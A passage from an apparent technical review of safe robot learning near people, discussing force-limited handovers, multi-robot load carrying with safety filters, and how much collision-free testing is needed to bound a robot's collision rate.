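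These results concern efficiency. Less replanning probably means fewer close encounters, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often the robot touched an arm. The system's safety depends on the motion planner, which checks the path against where the arms are now, not everywhere they could move. The team also demonstrated the trained policy with a real person, tracked by a stereo camera, but did not report a collision rate. The person kept moving to different parts of the table, and the robot picked six of the twelve blocks from areas the person was not using.

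### Taking a small object from an open hand

Some tasks require the robot to touch the person. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a UR3e arm to pick small objects such as screws from a person's palm. The arm can't do this without contact, so they defined safety as keeping the force on the hand to at most 50 N.

The policy learned in simulation, where a flat 0.5 kg plate represented the hand. It was rewarded for gentle contact and penalized for forces above 50 N. When the reward counted only reaching the object, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded 50 N. Adding force to the reward reduced this to 13%, and adding terms for smooth movement and a slower approach reduced it to 0.2%.

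Mulkana and colleagues compared the policy with two methods that limit an expected cost:

| | Successful attempts | Attempts above 50 N |
|---|---|---|
| *ContactRL* | 87.2% | 0.2% |
| Lagrangian method | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 33.3% | 2.4% |

The Lagrangian method was as safe as *ContactRL* but succeeded much less often. The paper reports one violation each for *ContactRL* and the Lagrangian method and seven for constrained policy optimization, so the safety figures are based on very few events.

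For the real robot, Mulkana and colleagues added a shield that limits the kinetic energy of the gripper to 0.30 J. With the moving mass of 0.93 kg that they assume, this allows a speed of up to 0.8 m/s. They argue that the shield also guarantees a force below 50 N, but that depends on how far the hand gives way. If it yields like a spring over a distance $x$, the highest force is

$$F=\frac{2E}{x}.$$

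At 0.30 J, the force stays below 50 N only if the hand and the object together yield by at least 12 mm. A hand held in the air easily yields that much, but one resting on a table may not.

Twelve people then took part in 360 real handovers, the largest test with real people among the studies discussed here. The highest force was below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. This is reassuring for this task, but the participants were careful, as Mulkana and colleagues had told them to be, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot. In separate tests, the robot came within 1 cm of its target only half the time.

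The trials do not show how much the learned policy contributed, because they included no comparison with an ordinary slow movement under the same shield. The paper also does not explain why the degrees of freedom in its statistical analysis correspond to eight participants instead of twelve.

### Carrying a load together

When a person and two robots carry a table together, the person feels the robots' movements through the load, and each carrier's corrections affect the others. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for this situation. A safety filter searches for the smallest change to the carriers' proposed actions that satisfies a set of barrier conditions.

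In simulation, three robots carried a load through nine courses with narrow gates and corridors. The table gives the averages over all nine.

| | Successful runs | Steps with a collision, per 1,000 | Runs in which the load fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Filter added | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| *SAGE* | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter prevented almost all collisions but more than doubled the number of dropped loads. Li and colleagues attribute the lost performance to how the policies learn. If the filter limits speed to 1 m/s, for example, proposals of 2 m/s and 3 m/s both become 1 m/s, so the learner gets no signal that the second was worse. Information is lost in the same way when a backup policy replaces an action.

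*SAGE* uses a softened version of the filter to calculate policy updates. The softened filter divides the excess over the limit by $1+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ sets its strictness. With $\kappa=4$, the two proposals become 1.2 and 1.4 m/s, so the learner can distinguish them. The exact filter still determines what the simulated robots do. The softened filter alone reduced the share of proposals that broke a safety rule from 24.2% to 12.4%. A second change coordinates the learning of the three carriers, which otherwise update their policies separately.

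No simulated carrier was a person, so the collision figures do not measure the risk to one. In the real trials, two Unitree G1 humanoids carried a board with a human partner, four times in each of two formations. The system measured the person's movements and adjusted only the robots' actions. The smallest clearance from an obstacle was about 9 cm. Li and colleagues present these trials as evidence that the system works on real robots, and eight runs are too few to support a stronger claim. They also state that the filter's guarantee requires an accurate prediction of the next step and at least one action that meets all the conditions.

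### How the people behaved

The studies used very different stand-ins for a person:

| Task | Person during learning | Person in tests of the finished policy | Reaction to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching in Human | Simulated | Simulated | None |
| Reaching with the stopping check | Recorded | Recorded | None |
| Delivering a cup | Recorded | Recorded, then real | None; the real person had instructions to ignore the robot |
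| Clearing blocks | Simulated arms | Simulated, then real | None in simulation; not stated for the real person |
| Taking an object from a palm | Simulated hand | Simulated, then twelve real people | Some helped the robot |
| Carrying a load | None; three robots | Three robots, then one real partner | The partner carried the load too |

No robot in these studies learned beside a real person. Liu and colleagues explain that training from scratch on a real robot would take impractically long and that someone would have to reset the scene after every episode. At 30 steps per second, a person would have to sit next to the robot for 18.5 hours to train it on the cup task. A stopping check would at least make training beside a person conceivable, because its guarantee does not depend on how well the policy has learned.

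Real people would also react to the robot. Someone who sees the arm coming will usually pull a hand away, but they may instead move in the same direction as an arm that is moving to avoid them, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor. A backup policy trained with a figure that ignores the robot has not been trained on such reactions, and none of these studies measured how often they happen. A test that measured this would have to record both movements and establish, for each near miss, whether the person or the robot made room.

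## How much testing would show that such a robot is safe enough?

Several of the robots tested with people had no collisions. This result puts an upper limit on a robot's collision rate, and the limit depends on how long the test lasted.

### What a clean record proves

If the hazard rate $\lambda$ is constant, a test of length $T$ passes without a collision with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which only one such test in twenty would stay clean:

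$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. After $n$ operations without one, the risk may still be as high as $3/n$. For 30 trials or fewer, the exact formula $1-0.05^{1/n}$ is more accurate. *Physical AI* gives 13.9% for 20 robot trials without a failure and 5.8% for 50. The robot that carried a cup past a distracted person 25 times without touching them could therefore still collide in up to 11% of trials.

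For continuous operation, the rule gives these limits:

| Test without a collision | Highest collision rate it allows |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.5 per hour |
| 20,000 s (5.6 hours) | 0.54 per hour, or one every 6,700 s |
| 2,400 hours | One in 800 hours |
| 3 million hours | One in a million hours |

The first row gives the length of Kiemel's test of the braking check for each combination of robot and task. That test alone would be weak evidence, and the induction argument is stronger. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a proof makes it more probable that a system has no faults at all, while a test puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail.

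The third row corresponds to a 99% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift. Ten robots working day and night could complete that test in ten days. The test in the last row would take one robot about 340 years, or 100 robots more than three years. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, also gives a requirement of three million hours, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. Similarly, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

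A robot also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. One that averages one collision per million hours has only a 5% chance of getting through three million hours without a collision. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is 74%. The test can allow for one collision, but only if the engineers plan from the start to run it for about 4.7 million hours. They can't restart the count after each collision and report only the collision-free period that follows, because any robot will eventually have a long one.

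### What "more than 20,000 s" means

The longest times Kiemel and colleagues report are lower limits: more than 2,000 s for some tests with background simulations, more than 20,000 s for two throwing arms and more than 40,000 s for two backup policies. Their paper does not give the length of these runs or the number of collisions. In the dissertation, Kiemel says only that collisions were extremely rare or hardly ever happened, so it is unclear whether there were any.

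The 3/T rule applies only if there were none. With one collision in a test of fixed length, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. Three quite different tests could all produce the entry "more than 20,000 s":

| Possible test | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 21,000 s in total, one collision | 0.81 per hour |
| 20,000 s in total, no collision | 0.54 per hour |
| Ten runs of 20,000 s, no collision | 0.054 per hour |

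The figure of 0.54 collisions an hour is therefore an illustration, not a bound that the paper establishes. The reaching arms had between 19 and 38 collisions an hour, so any of the three tests would still show that the throwing arm in Human is much safer than they are, but none would show that it is safe enough to work beside a person all day.

### Hours from a simulator

A simulator can supply the missing hours of testing. In Human, computing a movement with the risk network took up to 18.6% of the movement's duration on a desktop processor. At that speed, 1,000 such processors could compute three million hours of movement in a little over three weeks, if simulating the rest of the scene took no extra time.

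Littlewood and Strigini point out that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but engineers now have to trust the test harness, which creates the test situations, and the test oracle, which decides whether a run counts as a failure. For a robot arm, the harness includes the model of how people move, and the oracle is the simulator's collision detector. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the simulator reproduces the real collision rate. More simulated hours can make the statistical uncertainty as small as the engineer likes, but they don't reduce the engineer's 10% doubt about the simulator.

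Real tests can reduce that doubt if they take place where collisions are frequent. The backup policy in Ball collides about 42 times an hour in simulation. Engineers could run the same policy on a real arm while a machine throws foam balls at it in the same way. If the simulator is accurate, the arm should be hit about 30 to 55 times in an hour, so a real rate twice as high would show up within the hour. The engineers would still have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for frequent collisions is also accurate for rare ones.

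Testing some assumptions does not require a robot. The stopping check by Thumm and Althoff assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. Cameras at many ordinary workbenches could record at the same time how often a joint exceeds that speed.

### When the assumptions fail

Ladkin lists strict conditions for using failure-free hours as evidence. The probability of failure must not depend on what happened earlier, the test must detect every failure, and the inputs must have the same distribution as in later use. The failure rate must therefore be constant, which it isn't during training because the policy keeps changing, so only hours run with the final policy can count. In Ball, the danger also rises and falls with each throw. Counting throws instead of seconds helps, although the arm's posture after one throw still affects its chance of failure on the next.

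The condition on inputs is the hardest to meet, because the simulations of Kiemel and colleagues simplify the world in four ways.

Kiemel assumes that the robot does not influence how the obstacles move. Real people could react to the robot, which could make the real collision rate lower or higher than the simulated one by an unknown amount. A first test could keep the policy fixed and replace the simulated person with one who withdraws from the robot, then with one who sometimes dodges the wrong way.

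**The tests assume that the robot knows exactly where everything is.** Kiemel and colleagues leave sensor errors to future work, but the 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues with a dodging humanoid suggest how much these errors matter. In simulation, the policy later used on the real robot failed about 1.6 times as often with the camera as with exact information about the ball, and the version that enforced the stricter rule during operation failed five times as often. These factors don't transfer directly to a robot arm, but they are large enough to make a collision rate measured with perfect information unreliable.

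Delay adds a further error. Kiemel warns that filtering and transmission can delay real sensor data. If the data are 50 ms old, a ball flying at 5 m/s has moved 25 cm since it was measured, and a hand moving at 2 m/s has moved 10 cm. The computer can correct a known delay for the ball, whose path is predictable, but the hand may have changed direction.

**The forecast is right.** This is the only one of the four assumptions that Kiemel and colleagues tested by removing it. In Human, with a background simulation of 20 backup steps, the arm lasted more than 27 times as long when the simulation was given the hands' future movements.

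The full-forecast version of the risk network needs a forecast of only the next 0.1 s. If a hand accelerates at 10 m/s² during that time, a forecast that assumes constant speed is wrong by 5 cm. In Human, such errors could remove little advantage, because even with exact forecasts the full-forecast version lasted longer at only one of the two thresholds.

**The test uses the same setup as the training.** The braking check still worked after Kiemel moved a monitor, because its simulation included the monitor's new position. A risk network receives only the state of the arm and of the moving objects, so its estimates would still be based on where the table and everything on it were during training. Moving the table would require new training data and a new test.

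Even a change that seems irrelevant can matter. Ladkin describes software whose developer was certain that it did not depend on satellite navigation. When the assessors jammed the satellite signal, the software soon stopped working properly. *Physical AI* adds that using a different control rate or a different amount of past sensor data changes the system under evaluation. Test hours collected before such a change are therefore evidence about a different robot. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) explains that tests of mean time to failure likewise refer to a specified period under defined conditions.

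### What an average hides

The mean time until collision does not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. An arm with 4 kg of moving mass has 0.02 J of kinetic energy at 0.1 m/s and 8 J at 2 m/s, which is 400 times as much. A measurement that ends at the first collision also cannot show whether the arm keeps pushing afterward.

The average also doesn't show when or with whom collisions happen. Ten collisions in ten sessions could mean one in each session or all ten with the same person, perhaps someone left-handed who reaches across the arm. In the second case, the robot is ten times as dangerous for that person as it is on average.

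Failures in robot experiments cluster. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measured how a robot spends its time while practising without human resets. The robot failed in 19 of 47 attempts at placing an object, compared with 2 of 32 attempts at retrieving one. These were failed tasks, not collisions, but clustered collisions would pose the same statistical problem. The paper notes that its confidence intervals are too optimistic because they treat the attempts as independent.

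The same problem affects the 360 handovers by Mulkana and colleagues, in which the force on the hand always stayed below 10 N. If all 360 were independent, the probability of a handover exceeding 10 N would be at most about 0.8%. But only twelve people took part. If the result depends mainly on the person, the sample size is effectively twelve, and the robot might exceed 10 N with up to 22% of people. The effective sample size is probably between 12 and 360, and estimating it would require the results for each person.

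### What a report should contain

*Physical AI* cites a review of robot learning that found inadequate reporting of trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and types of failure. The next table applies a minimum reporting list to the reaching arm in *Human* that has the state-and-action network and the looser threshold.

| What to report | What Kiemel and colleagues report |
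|---|---|
| Collisions per hour, with an interval | About 37.5 (from the mean of 96 s), no interval |
| Number of collisions and total test time | Not stated |
| Speed or force of each contact | Not stated |
| Collisions for each session or person | Not stated; one type of simulated person |
| Action adjustment rate | 6.5% at the start, 10.0% after training |
| Task performance | 0.79 targets per second |
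| Collisions during training | Not stated for Human |

The adjustment rate and task performance belong in the list because an arm can avoid collisions by doing nothing. A confidence interval would take little testing at such a high collision rate. About 100 collisions are enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, and this arm would produce them in less than three hours of simulated work.

Results from training matter most if the robot learns in the real world. For the reaching task in Space, Kiemel plots the share of eight-second episodes without a collision. With the risk network, almost all episodes were collision-free from the start, while without it the share rose slowly. The benefit is clear, but the plot is too coarse to give a safety figure. Even if 99% of such episodes were collision-free, the robot would have about 4.5 collisions an hour.

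Researchers should also state in advance how they will decide when to stop testing. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that lets them stop early without increasing the risk of a wrong conclusion. This test needed up to 32% fewer trials to compare two policies.

### Failures of a safety function

Machine builders already work with very small failure rates, such as one dangerous failure in a million hours. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a to e. Level d requires an average probability of a dangerous failure between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ per hour. A learned policy's collision rate is also a rate per hour, but it measures something different.

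A safety function is a specific protective task, such as cutting power to the motors when someone crosses a light beam. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the function from working when needed, even if nobody is nearby at the time. Engineers calculate its probability from the failure rates of the components, the redundancy of the circuit and the share of faults that self-tests detect, not from accident counts.

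The calculation mainly covers random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. Ladkin explains that the related standard IEC 61508 also applies its numerical limits to safety functions and treats software failures as systematic. A neural network that misjudges a certain hand movement makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, so adding a second copy does not help the way adding a second relay would. Testing cannot easily cover what the calculation leaves out. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508 recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

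A safety function can therefore be extremely reliable and still not prevent collisions. If the arm in Ball had a braking function that failed only once in ten million hours, and no other fallback, a ball would still hit the arm every 21 s on average, or about 170 times an hour, even while the function worked perfectly.

Where stopping does protect people, the collision rate depends on how often the stopping function fails and how often the learned policy would collide without it. Suppose the stopping function prevents every collision while it works, fails once in a million hours, and is checked after every eight hours of operation. A failure then goes unnoticed for four hours on average. If the policy would collide 37.5 times an hour without protection, almost every failure leads to a collision, so the collision rate is about one in a million hours. If the policy would collide only once in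 1,000 hours, about 0.4% of failures lead to a collision, and the rate falls to about one in 250 million hours.
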